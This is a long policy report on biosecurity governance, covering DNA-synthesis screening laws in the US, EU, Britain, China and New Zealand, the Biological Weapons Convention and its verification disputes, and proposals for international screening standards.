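H.R. 10197, the House bill, also has support from both parties. It is probably the bill from Representatives Pfluger (R) and Houlahan (D) that ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls narrower than the Senate's. NTI sees strengths in each and wants Congress to merge them into a law that also covers resellers and makers of benchtop synthesizers, whether they sell to Americans or foreigners. The Commerce Department would have one year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NTI hopes the law will pass early in the next Congress, which opens in January 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

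A law would also last longer than the current policy, which a future president could withdraw as easily as President Trump withdrew the AI order that led to the 2024 framework.

### The June letter

On 3 June 2026, a group of scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter calling for mandatory record-keeping and for companies to be required to screen DNA and RNA orders before filling them. *Open Letter* (2026), in the biotechnology trade publication GEN, described screening as a rare point of consensus among the group. ChinaTalk lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the people behind the letter. The White House policy that followed in November meets the demand for screening only for purchases by federal grant holders.

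The heads of AI companies have an obvious interest in DNA screening. ChinaTalk observes that the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers and that screening costs AI developers little. The argument for screening doesn't depend on their motives, but their support would be stronger evidence for it if they had to pay.

### Cost, capture and the limits of American law

The oldest objection to a law is that it would be slow to change. That worry led officials to choose guidance in 2007, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argued for voluntary guidelines for the same reason. But the guidance then went 13 years without a revision. If a law required an agency to update its technical rules every two years, those rules could well change faster than the guidance did, provided the agency had the staff.

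Cost is a more serious concern. Besides the charge to customers, Esvelt expects the new policy to create a lot of work for research institutions' biosafety officers. The costs also fall unevenly on suppliers. Ash spends $60,000 a year on screening, or $6 an order. If most of that pays for software and staff that any supplier would need, a competitor with 1,000 orders a year would spend nearly $60 an order.

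This is why critics worry about regulatory capture, in which established companies shape a rule to suit themselves. Mehta and Hopkins, who favour a mandate, acknowledge that large suppliers can comply more easily and stand to gain. They propose a market in outside screening services that work to public NIST standards, so that small firms need not build their own systems. Free software from SecureDNA and from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization, could reduce the cost further if NIST verifies it. But Mehta and Hopkins also warn that requiring outside screening before the services and tests are ready could shrink the market. Large suppliers would support a law whether they mainly wanted to end unfair competition or to burden smaller rivals, so their support does not show which motive is stronger. The details of the rules will show more, especially how much certification costs and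 whether free tools qualify.

American law also has limited reach abroad. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. A buyer abroad could order from one of the others. Mehta and Hopkins reply that American customers make 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases, so many foreign suppliers would comply to keep them. That argument is stronger for a law covering all American sales than for the present policy, which affects only purchases made with federal money.

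State laws could fill some of the domestic gap, but their requirements could differ. Suppliers ship to every state, so if two states chose different cutoffs or record-keeping periods, a supplier would have to run two systems or apply the stricter rule everywhere. That risk is still small. California has had a law since 2022 on gene synthesis purchases by its public universities. A bill from Assemblymember Alex Bores would require screening in New York, and in February 2026 Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced AB 1864 in California, which covers both DNA suppliers and equipment makers. Mehta and Hopkins, using the legislature's records from June, listed AB 1864 as still a bill. The two-year session has since ended, so the bill has lapsed unless both houses passed it by the end of August. Congress could prevent conflicting requirements by overriding state rules, but a weak federal law that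 did so would also stop states from requiring more.

Gronvall considers screening necessary but "only one of many" measures, since even under the best-drafted law scientists could alter DNA without ordering it from a supplier. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural epidemic.

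## How do Britain, the European Union and China combine promotion with oversight?

The European Union is considering the kind of screening law that Congress has yet to pass. The screening duties are in a bill whose main purpose is to help the biotechnology industry grow. Britain and China also promote and oversee biotechnology, but they divide the two tasks differently.

Separating promotion from oversight matters because officials responsible for an industry's growth have a reason to regulate it leniently. Congress abolished the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. But an overseer with no part in the industry may not understand it well.

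### Britain: new guidance beside older laws

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promotes engineering biology in Britain and also wrote the country's guidance on screening DNA orders. It published the *National Vision* of 2023 and houses the Regulatory Innovation Office, which tries to speed up approvals for new technologies. Other bodies enforce the older laws. The Health and Safety Executive covers genetic engineering in laboratories, while the Home Office and the police cover the security of dangerous pathogens.

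British policy first treated the risks as a matter of good research practice. The 2012 roadmap made "responsible research and innovation" one of its five themes. Researchers were to think about possible harms and talk to the people their work might affect while they could still change the design. The main funder of engineering research later summed this up as "anticipate, reflect, engage and act". Social scientists joined some publicly funded centres to help with this. The approach can improve a project whose leaders mean well, but it has no effect on someone who intends harm, and a company that takes no public money can ignore it.

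The *Biological Security Strategy* of June 2023 dealt with misuse more directly. It groups the government's work under four headings: understand, prevent, detect and respond. The Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, coordinates the departments involved. The government reviewed progress in a 2025 implementation report, which is a weaker check than an outside audit because the departments that carry out the strategy also supply the evidence of their progress.

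In screening guidance published in October 2024, Britain's science department asked DNA suppliers and the makers of benchtop synthesizers to check both sequences and customers. The guidance is voluntary and created no new offence or inspector. To make it binding, ministers would need a new act or a suitable power under an existing one.

British law is stricter with laboratories that buy the most dangerous genetic sequences than with the companies that sell them, which have only guidance on screening. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, anyone who keeps a listed pathogen or toxin, or some genetic material from a listed pathogen, must tell the Home Office, whoever pays for the work. Police can inspect the premises and require better security, and an occupier who fails to comply can go to prison.

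### The European Union: growth and policing in one bill

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. The European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*, a summary of the bill, lists seven specific objectives, one of which is to prevent misuse and strengthen defences against biological threats. Most of the others concern money, manufacturing and faster approval.

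The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) opens mostly with the case for growth. Over six years, 66 of the 67 European biotechnology companies that went public did so on stock exchanges outside the EU. Approval for a clinical trial in several EU countries takes 113 days on average, while most competing regions decide within 60. The bill would shorten trial approvals and let regulators supervise tests of products that fit no existing approval route. It would also create a class of "strategic" health projects that get help with permits and finance. National officials would have one month to assess an application for that status. Projects to detect engineered pathogens or prevent misuse could qualify, so the bill treats some biosecurity work as an industry to promote.

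The Commission also gives an economic reason for oversight. Screening rules differ between member states, and some states have none. This raises costs for companies that sell across borders and puts companies that must screen in the same position as the hypothetical supplier Ash.

#### What a supplier would have to do

Suppose the vaccine laboratory from the earlier examples were in Lyon and ordered its viral gene from a German supplier. The supplier would first need to know whether the gene is a sequence of concern. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) define that as synthetic DNA or RNA of at least 50 letters that meets one of three tests:

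- it matches a virus on international control lists, or a listed bacterium if the sequence is itself a significant hazard, and is not a harmless stretch that unregulated organisms share;
- scientists would reasonably expect it to make an organism better at causing disease, even if it comes from an unlisted one;
- it could form a longer sequence of concern when combined with other pieces that the same supplier sold the customer within 12 months.

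The definition therefore starts from a list and adds a test of function, combining the two methods American officials have gone back and forth between.

If the gene qualifies, the supplier must establish who the customer is, where she works, whether the institution is genuine and what she wants the gene for. It must then judge whether she has a "legitimate need". Her publications and evidence of suitable facilities would count in her favour. A supplier that has made an equivalent check within the past five years can skip most of this if the new order is similar to earlier ones. It must still record the sale and keep the record for three years, compared with eight under the new American policy.

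The supplier must refuse any order that gives it reasonable grounds to doubt the customer's intentions. It must report the order to a national contact point linked to the police within 24 hours of deciding that the order is suspicious. The bill lists warning signs, such as delivery to a home address or an offer to pay more than the market price. Online marketplaces must also watch for these signs, as must universities that pass such material to another institution, even free of charge.

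Unlike those in the American policy, these duties apply to every supplier in the EU, regardless of who the customer is or who funds the work, and they cover exports as well as domestic sales. The EU bill is looser on technical standards. A supplier can hardly identify a sequence of concern without screening software, but the articles on misuse do not say how accurate the software must be or who should test it. The Commission may issue guidance on such matters, whereas the American policy requires tools that the federal standards agency has verified.

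The rules for benchtop synthesizers are similarly loose. The machines are products of concern, so a seller must check that the buyer has a legitimate need for one. Any machine supplied in the EU must also contain a mechanism that screens for sequences of concern, without storing the reference data in a form that users could extract. But unlike the American policy for new machines, the article does not explicitly require a machine to refuse a job when it finds a match. Owners would not have to replace the machines they already have.

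#### Inspectors and fines

Each member state would name an inspection authority with the power to demand records, visit premises and make test purchases. The authority would also have to audit suppliers, concentrating on the riskiest. If a company broke the rules deliberately or negligently, the state could fine it up to 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover for the previous year.

A maximum fine of 5 per cent of turnover may be too small to deter small suppliers. If Birch sold 10,000 genes a year at $100 each, its turnover would be $1 million and the largest possible fine $50,000. Screening at $6 an order would cost it $60,000. Birch would therefore save money by not screening, even if inspectors caught it and fined it the maximum once a year. The same holds for any company whose screening costs more than 5 per cent of what it charges, and that share rises as DNA gets cheaper. The bill does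 require member states to make their penalties dissuasive, so a government could add others, such as suspending a company's right to trade.

#### Who promotes and who oversees?

The Commission would have a role in both promotion and oversight. It would approve the most important strategic projects, and it could amend the list of products of concern without a new law, which partly answers the old objection that legislation is too slow to keep up with biology. A steering group would advise the Commission on which of those projects to approve and help member states coordinate enforcement of the misuse rules.

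The Commission would choose up to 25 independent experts for a separate advisory group on biosecurity. The group would recommend changes to the list, advise on audits and watch for risks from AI models used in biology. It could issue a formal alert about some of those models, but it could not change the list itself or fine anyone.

Member states would remain responsible for inspection. Each would have to name an authority to assess strategic projects and an authority to inspect suppliers, but the bill does not require the two to be separate, so a country could give both jobs to its industry ministry.

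### A faster track for modified microbes

A companion directive would loosen the rules for selling genetically modified micro-organisms, which companies are developing as fertilisers, pollution treatments and sensors for spoiled food. The present law dates from 2001 and was written mainly for modified plants. Microbes take much less time and money to develop than plants, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) warns that a product could therefore be obsolete before it reaches the market. The draft would create a "low-risk" category with a simpler approval procedure.

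The Commission relies on an opinion from the EU's food safety agency, which concluded in June 2024 that any hazard comes from the change made to a microbe, regardless of the method. The agency also thought some modified microbes needed less risk assessment than other modified organisms. The opinion supports a lighter procedure for some products, but the evidence is recent. In a 2021 study, the Commission found that knowledge about microbes made with the newest techniques was limited or lacking, especially on safety.

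The Commission also proposed the directive without a formal impact assessment, citing political urgency. It promised a staff analysis instead, which it published as *European Biotech Act* (European Commission, 2026) in May 2026, five months after the proposal the analysis was meant to support. EuropaBio (2025), the industry's trade association, backed specific rules for modified microbes and wanted regulators to include these microbes in the supervised trials planned for food products.

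EU governments accepted the faster procedure but added a time limit. The Commission had proposed that permission to sell a modified microbe should never expire. On 16 June 2026 the Council of member-state ministers agreed to limit the first permission to ten years, as National Law Review's *Council of the EU Agrees on Mandate on Measures to Advance Biotechnology* (2026) reports. A renewal would normally have no end date, so regulators would have one scheduled chance to review how a product had behaved outside the laboratory. A microbe that had spread by then might be impossible to recover.

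The Council also replaced the term "low-risk" with "eligible for an expedited procedure" because the old label implied that every other modified microbe was high-risk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*.

Neither law was close to adoption in the summer of 2026. Parliament still had to settle its position on the directive before negotiating with the Council. The main bill, which contains the duties on DNA suppliers, was further behind. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reported that the bill was waiting for translation into all the EU's languages before formal scrutiny, though both institutions had begun to look at it. In *European biotech act*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, Amand-Eeckhout (2026) expected the Commission to propose a second act, on industrial biotechnology, later in the year.

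### China: broad powers, little public evidence

China already has a binding Biosecurity Law, which took effect on 15 April 2021. It covers biotechnology research as well as epidemics, laboratory safety, human genetic material, invasive species and biological weapons, and it applies to both private companies and public institutes. The national security leadership directs policy, and a coordinating body brings together the ministries for health, agriculture, science and other fields. Those ministries also promote biotechnology, so the officials who support a project and those who inspect it may work for the same minister.

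China's biosecurity law sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only an organisation legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and it must first obtain approval or register the project. Buyers must also register purchases of listed equipment and biological agents, which private individuals may not own. This goes further than the American screening policy, but its effect depends on what officials list. The law does not itself require DNA suppliers to screen orders, an important omission because about a third of the world's makers of gene-length DNA are Chinese.

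In China, ethics review adds a second check. Under trial rules that took effect in December 2023, universities, hospitals and companies that work in sensitive fields must appoint ethics committees, which review projects first. Outside experts must then review the most sensitive projects again, including any attempt to create a new species that could seriously affect human health or the environment. Chinese scientists also helped to write the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary international code of conduct.

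The penalties are severe on paper. An organisation that does prohibited research faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan (roughly $140,000 to $1.4 million), or more if it profited heavily. The people responsible can be barred from the field for ten years or for life.

The best-known enforcement cases predate the law. In 2018 the science ministry published penalties against companies and a hospital for mishandling human genetic material. In 2019 a court imprisoned the scientist responsible for the first gene-edited babies. That year a vaccine factory in Lanzhou also let brucellosis bacteria escape in its exhaust, infecting thousands of people, and the authorities then withdrew its licences for the vaccines involved. These cases show that the Chinese state punishes some offenders, at least after the harm has become public.

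Outsiders know far less about prevention. They have little systematic evidence of how often inspectors visit laboratories, how many projects officials refuse, or whether ethics committees stop work that their own institutions want. This is partly because of the language barrier, but more because of official secrecy about biosecurity. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology may be right that the law mainly extends state control over research. Such control could also make research safer, but there is too little public evidence to tell how often it does.

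### New Zealand: control at the border

New Zealand has a small market that depends on foreign suppliers, so border control is its strongest tool. Under the Biosecurity Act 1993, the Ministry for Primary Industries sets standards for imports that carry a biological risk, and officials can stop a parcel that doesn't meet them. A screening requirement in such a standard can influence foreign suppliers that New Zealand's inspectors could never visit, but it does not cover DNA that someone makes on a machine already in the country.

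Developing or releasing a genetically modified organism there also requires approval under a 1996 law, which directs regulators to be cautious where the science is uncertain. A bill introduced in December 2024 would relax these rules.

### The four compared

| | Britain | EU, as proposed | China | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promotes | Science department | Commission and member states | Planning, science, health and agriculture ministries | Business and innovation ministry |
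| Who oversees | Safety regulator, Home Office, police; science department for screening guidance | National inspectors, with Commission support | Largely the same ministries | Primary industries ministry, environmental regulator |
| Same body? | For DNA screening, yes | In part | Mostly | No |
| What binds private firms | Laws on listed pathogens and genetic engineering; screening is voluntary | Customer checks, refusal and reporting | Approval or registration of riskier research; ethics review | Import standards; approval of modified organisms |
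| Enforcement | Inspections and prosecution under the older laws | Audits, test purchases, fines up to 5 per cent of turnover | Fines and bans; little known about routine checks | Seizure at the border; prosecution |
| Posture towards misuse | Permissive on DNA orders, stricter on listed pathogens | Precautionary | Precautionary on paper | Precautionary on imports |

On Paarlberg's scale from promotional to preventive, Britain, the EU and China are all promotional in their research spending, but they differ on misuse. Britain is permissive towards DNA suppliers, because it lets them decide whether to screen. China's written rules are precautionary, since riskier research needs approval or registration. They are close to preventive for private individuals, who are not allowed to own listed materials. China's practice could be anywhere between permissive and precautionary. New Zealand's rules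 on modified organisms are the clearest precautionary case, because the statute makes uncertainty a reason for caution.

The EU's proposals would tighten some rules and loosen others. The EU has no common screening rule today, which on Paarlberg's reasoning is a permissive choice. The Biotech Act would make screening policy precautionary, because a DNA supplier would have to refuse a customer on reasonable doubt, even without proof of bad intent. The companion directive would move some modified microbes from precautionary review towards permissive review. The two changes are compatible, since a company can sell a harmless soil bacterium more quickly while its DNA supplier checks customers more carefully. But the Council has agreed its position only on the directive, so the looser rules could become law before the stricter ones.

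## What do existing treaties require, and who checks?

China, New Zealand, Britain and the EU's member states regulate their laboratories differently, but all belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons. The treaty had 189 parties by September 2025, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper by its small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit. Egypt and Syria have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Israel has done neither. No international body inspects laboratories to see whether the parties comply.

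### A ban defined by purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bars states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (treaty text reproduced by NTI). It also bans weapons and equipment for delivering them. The article does not mention the use of biological weapons because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned it. In 1996 the parties agreed that the convention in effect bans use as well.

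Article I does not list organisms, so diplomats have not had to amend it as biologists found or designed new hazards. For example, it already applied to the viruses, never seen in nature, that scientists had reportedly used AI to design. The chair of the treaty's working group pointed to recent reports of those viruses in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie.

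Article IV requires each party to take any measures necessary to prohibit the same activities on its territory. Each party decides what is necessary, and some have been slow to act. The United States ratified in 1975 but did not make it a crime for private citizens to possess biological weapons until 1990.

In return for giving up biological weapons, the parties were promised help with peaceful biology. Article X commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. This promise causes constant arguments about trade. If Berlin refuses a German firm a licence to sell a fermenter to an Iranian vaccine maker, Germany can cite Article III, which forbids helping anyone to acquire biological weapons, while Iran can say that the refusal breaks Article X. No institution settles such disputes, and *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that each state interprets for itself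 what the article requires.

### One laboratory, two possible programmes

Compliance with the purpose test is hard to verify. A government institute that makes anthrax vaccine for cattle, for example, needs live bacteria, steel tanks to grow them in, and sealed rooms to protect its staff. A weapons programme could use all of these, so a visitor could not tell the institute's purpose from its equipment alone.

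Quantity is a better clue. If the country's cattle need two million doses a year and the institute grows enough bacteria for ten million, its director should have to explain the difference. But he might say that many batches fail, or that he hopes to export. A small stock on the day of the visit also doesn't show how much the institute could grow a month later. An inspector would have to compare purchases, sales, staffing and budgets, and look for anything inconsistent with a vaccine programme. Even then, Article I allows a state to keep a dangerous agent to test defences against it.

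Inspectors can establish that a biological program has a hostile purpose, as the UN's did in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq said its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed, but the inspectors found that the country had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient that laboratories feed to microbes, than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. This took the inspectors four years, with powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country.

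### The Soviet programme and the complaints procedure

The Soviet Union hid much of its weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The United States asked for an explanation under Article V, which obliges parties to consult each other about problems, but it had no right to inspect the site. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. American and Russian researchers then mapped the victims and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

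A party still unsatisfied after consultation can complain to the Security Council under Article VI, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. No state tried this until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The UN Secretary-General can separately investigate a report that someone has used biological weapons, but not a suspicion that a state is making them.

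### Reports that few governments read

In 1986, while the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak was still unexplained, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly reports to reduce suspicion. These "confidence-building measures" now cover laboratories, defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, laws, past weapons work and vaccine factories.

A record 113 states reported in 2024, about 60 per cent of the parties, the secretariat's chief told a meeting in August 2025. The number that had never reported had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35. But 65 per cent of the states that had reported so far in 2025 let only other governments read their reports, according to the meeting transcript (United Nations, 2025).

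Governments seldom read each other's reports under the Biological Weapons Convention. The secretariat polled about 60 of the officials who handle the convention in their own countries, and only 7 per cent regularly read them, while 29 per cent never did. The secretariat's chief acknowledged that the sample was small and not necessarily representative. He also reminded delegates that the reports are no substitute for verification. The Soviet Union submitted reports from 1987 onwards that left out its biological weapons programme.

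### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol to verify compliance with the convention. It would have required states to declare their defence programmes and certain other facilities, and created an international organisation to visit some of these at random and investigate suspicious sites. The chair had produced a complete draft by the spring of 2001, but the United States rejected it in July.

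American officials argued that the visits would not catch a country that was cheating, because it could work at an undeclared site or clean up a declared one before the visitors arrived. They also feared that inspectors would learn drug companies' trade secrets and the weak points of American defences. Supporters, including the European Union, replied that a government would find it harder to maintain a false story if it had to declare its laboratories and answer questions about them, though nobody expected certainty. They added that hosts could shield sensitive equipment and papers that had no bearing on the treaty.

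Both sides could find support in the Soviet case. In January 1991 British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat sites. The Soviet authorities had had time to prepare the sites, and the hosts denied everything, but the visitors still left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme. However, the visits produced no proof that the hosts had to accept, and later talks failed to open Russia's military laboratories to Western visitors. On this evidence, the protocol would probably have made cheating riskier, but it could not have assured anyone that a country was complying.

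The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) observes that without that rule the other states could have continued, as several wanted to. But their protocol would not have bound the United States, which had an exceptionally large biotechnology industry and defence programme.

### The working group of 2022

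The parties did not agree to take up verification again until 2022, when they set up a working group to propose measures to strengthen the convention, including legally binding ones. The group covers seven topics, from national laws to help for a country that has been attacked, and it also works by consensus.

States had hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. By the end of its December session, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report. The annual meeting of all the parties opened the following Monday and was supposed to last three days. According to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), it closed the same evening because Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the previous two years. The dispute concerns how observers may take part. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting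 of States Parties* (2025) records that the meeting could not adopt its programme of work or its rules of procedure, though it agreed on dates for 2026.

The group made modest progress at a session in February 2026. In August, it lost most of the first day because some delegations would not confirm wording they had accepted in private. By the end of that week, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group is further from success than that figure makes it look, because the unsettled passages include some of the oldest disputes, and states can go back on every agreed paragraph if they do not accept the whole report.

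One of those disputes is about Article X. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refused export licence, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves. Guthrie identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have objected in recent sessions, while the great majority broadly supported the draft. In August the United States also questioned the draft's references to legally binding verification and opposed letting non-parties such as the EU pay into a fund for cooperation.

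Even if every state accepts the draft report, it will not lead directly to inspections. It would create one body for scientific advice and another for cooperation, and would have a new group discuss verification further. According to a United Nations transcript, a compromise read out in August would have that group discuss prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment.

As of late November 2026, the working group had one session left, scheduled for 7–11 December according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The parties were then due to meet on 14–16 December and set the dates of the next review conference, which must take place by the end of 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some individual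 delegates had begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol, which would avoid the quarrel over Article X but bans only the use of biological weapons.

### Four officials

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have paid for far more checking through the treaty's own agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its inspectors have verified the destruction of declared stockpiles, and they also visit chemical plants.

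| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500 |
| Yearly budget | About $1.4 million around 2020 | About €80 million in 2026 |
| Routine inspections | None | Yes |

The biological figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) and predates the secretariat's growth from three posts to four. The chemical figure is an inference from TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), in which the Russian state news agency quotes the organisation's head as saying that members had failed to pay about €20 million, a quarter of the budget. On these figures, the chemical body's budget is roughly sixty times as large. But the organisation cannot count on receiving that money, and its head has asked every division to pause operational work from 1 December.

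The secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention could not carry out inspections even with a larger budget, because the parties have given it only administrative work. It organises meetings, collects their yearly reports and trains officials to write them.

### What other agreements add

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member, including those outside the convention, to outlaw any attempt by terrorists or other private actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure related materials and control their export. The resolution does not define the "appropriate effective" measures it requires. A committee of the Security Council collects national reports and matches countries that need help with those that offer it, but it does not inspect or punish.

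The Australia Group is an informal arrangement among 42 countries and the EU to coordinate export controls. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods and apply them through their own licensing laws. The lists include pathogens, some of their genetic material, large fermenters, and automated synthesizers that can make DNA more than 1,500 letters long with few errors. An exporter needs a licence to ship such a machine, so an official can ask who wants it and why. Members also consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. But the controls do not cover domestic sales, and China and Russia are not members.

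The Convention on Biological Diversity, signed in 1992, protects species and ecosystems. Its Cartagena Protocol, in force since 2003, covers living modified organisms that cross borders. Before the first shipment of an organism intended for release, such as a modified seed or soil microbe, the exporter must get the importing country's consent. The importing country can refuse on the grounds that the science is uncertain, which makes this the most precautionary of the international rules. Organisms bound for a sealed laboratory do not need that consent. The United States has joined neither agreement.

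The International Health Regulations apply once people may already be falling ill. A government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that an event could become an international emergency, whether the cause is natural, accidental or deliberate. The WHO can act on information from other sources and ask the government to confirm it. But it cannot send investigators without that government's permission, and there is no penalty for reporting late.

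### An experiment between the treaties

Suppose a private company plans to make an animal virus more transmissible so it can test a vaccine, and orders some of the genes from a supplier abroad. The company's home country has no law on such research.

The company's experiment has a peaceful purpose, so it does not breach the Biological Weapons Convention. Resolution 1540 requires the government to have laws against private weapons programmes, but the experiment is not part of one. If the supplier's country applies the Australia Group's lists and the virus is on them, the genes may need an export licence. The licensing officer would check whether the buyer might make a weapon, but would have little reason to consider whether the experiment is worth the risk of an accident. The Cartagena Protocol's consent procedure does not apply as long as the virus stays in the laboratory. The International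 Health Regulations would require a report only if the virus escaped.

No treaty requires the supplier to screen the order, though it might do so voluntarily or because of a national law. No treaty requires a review of the experiment before it begins, or gives a neighbouring country that could suffer from an accident the right to be told about it.

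## What further international coordination has been proposed?

Alta Charo told a 2018 workshop that no international institution has both the mandate and the capacity to oversee dual-use biotechnology (Revill, Husbands and Bowman 2018, *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*). *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton 2024) calls the existing arrangements a "regime complex" of treaties, organisations and industry groups that overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. Most proposals for filling the gaps depend on persuasion, because governments have not agreed on anything stronger. The main exception depends on trade, since a country with many customers can require foreign suppliers to follow its rules in order to sell there.

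### Guidance for governments and scientists

In September 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. It covers laboratory accidents, theft and research that others could misuse. A health ministry with no policy on dual-use research could compare its existing laws with the framework's principles, decide who should review risky proposals, and adapt checklists written for governments, laboratories, funders and journals. A country that did this would probably have some way to review a company's plan to make an animal virus more transmissible. No treaty requires such a review. The framework is voluntary, however, and governments do not have to report whether they have used it.

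The Tianjin guidelines are meant for scientists and their employers. Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, completed them in 2021. They contain ten principles that a university or professional society can adapt for its own code of conduct, including principles on managing risk throughout a project and publishing the results carefully. A scientist who ignored them would face a penalty only if her employer or funder had made them a condition of her job or grant. Sue Meek, who chaired the committee that planned the 2018 workshop, saw no point in introducing a code in an organisation without a culture of taking compliance seriously.

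Even these voluntary principles have caused a diplomatic dispute over wording, although none of the proposed versions would oblige laboratories to do anything. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would have had the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention "welcome" the guidelines as one useful model. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the reference, and Iran wanted only to "take note" of the guidelines. CBW Events reports that China recalled that an earlier draft had said "endorse" and refused to accept anything weaker than "acknowledge".

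### A shared tool and a shared standard

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, gives DNA suppliers free screening software called the Common Mechanism. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped develop it. According to Zakaria and colleagues, some of whom work at IBBIS, the organization was based in Switzerland to avoid appearing aligned with one country's system. A small supplier can use the software to check orders without building its own database. If many suppliers used the same baseline, a customer whose order was flagged by one company would be less likely to find another that missed it.

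*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an article about the Common Mechanism, acknowledges that suppliers need further incentives to use this free screening software, particularly outside the United States. IBBIS found public evidence of screening at only 69 of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, though others may screen without saying so. It also interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who reported little or no screening by the companies they bought from. The main reason was that few of those countries have clear rules on DNA synthesis. A supplier that flagged an order there might have no ministry or police unit to report it to, so Zakaria and colleagues want governments to introduce policies and tools together.

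Zakaria and colleagues would also let suppliers start with simple measures. A company might first compare its orders with a recognised set of dangerous sequences, confirm the customer's institution and delivery address, keep records, and name one employee to handle suspicious orders. It could add more demanding checks later. They fear that if governments treat the most advanced methods as the minimum, companies in poorer countries will not take part. But basic software misses more dangerous sequences, especially those for proteins redesigned with AI, and customers may not know which level of screening a company has reached.

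The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, published ISO 20688-2 in 2024, the first globally negotiated technical standard on screening DNA orders. It applies to gene fragments, genes and whole genomes. ISO cannot compel anyone to adopt the standard, but a regulator can require it in a rule, or a large customer in a contract, and an auditor can then check that the supplier complies.

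One certificate that many countries accepted would save suppliers work. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that conflicting national rules could burden companies that sell internationally. For example, the proposed European law and the American policy already differ on how long suppliers must keep records. A shared standard can give governments common definitions and tests, but they would still have to change their laws to remove that difference.

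A promise to follow a standard also does not guarantee good screening. In the disputed test, 36 of 38 DNA suppliers shipped the requested material. Zakaria and colleagues report that these included 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, even though members commit to a common protocol. Anyone who relies on a certificate would therefore want to know both the supplier's written procedures and how it handles realistic orders.

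### Coordination without a treaty

In their 2026 article, Mehta and Hopkins argue that a US law could spread DNA screening to other countries without an international agreement. American customers buy so much synthetic DNA, they reason, that many foreign suppliers would screen to keep them if Congress required it for every sale. California's emissions limits work in a similar way, because car makers must meet them to sell there, wherever their factories are.

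Mehta and Hopkins expect two other developments to reinforce this pressure. Suppliers would want American rules to match the ISO standard, so that one certificate would be enough for several countries. Trade agreements could then commit governments to recognise each other's certificates. China has no national screening rule, but two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, take part in the industry consortium and say they screen. This shows that foreign companies will accept a common protocol without a national law, though access to American customers may not have been the reason.

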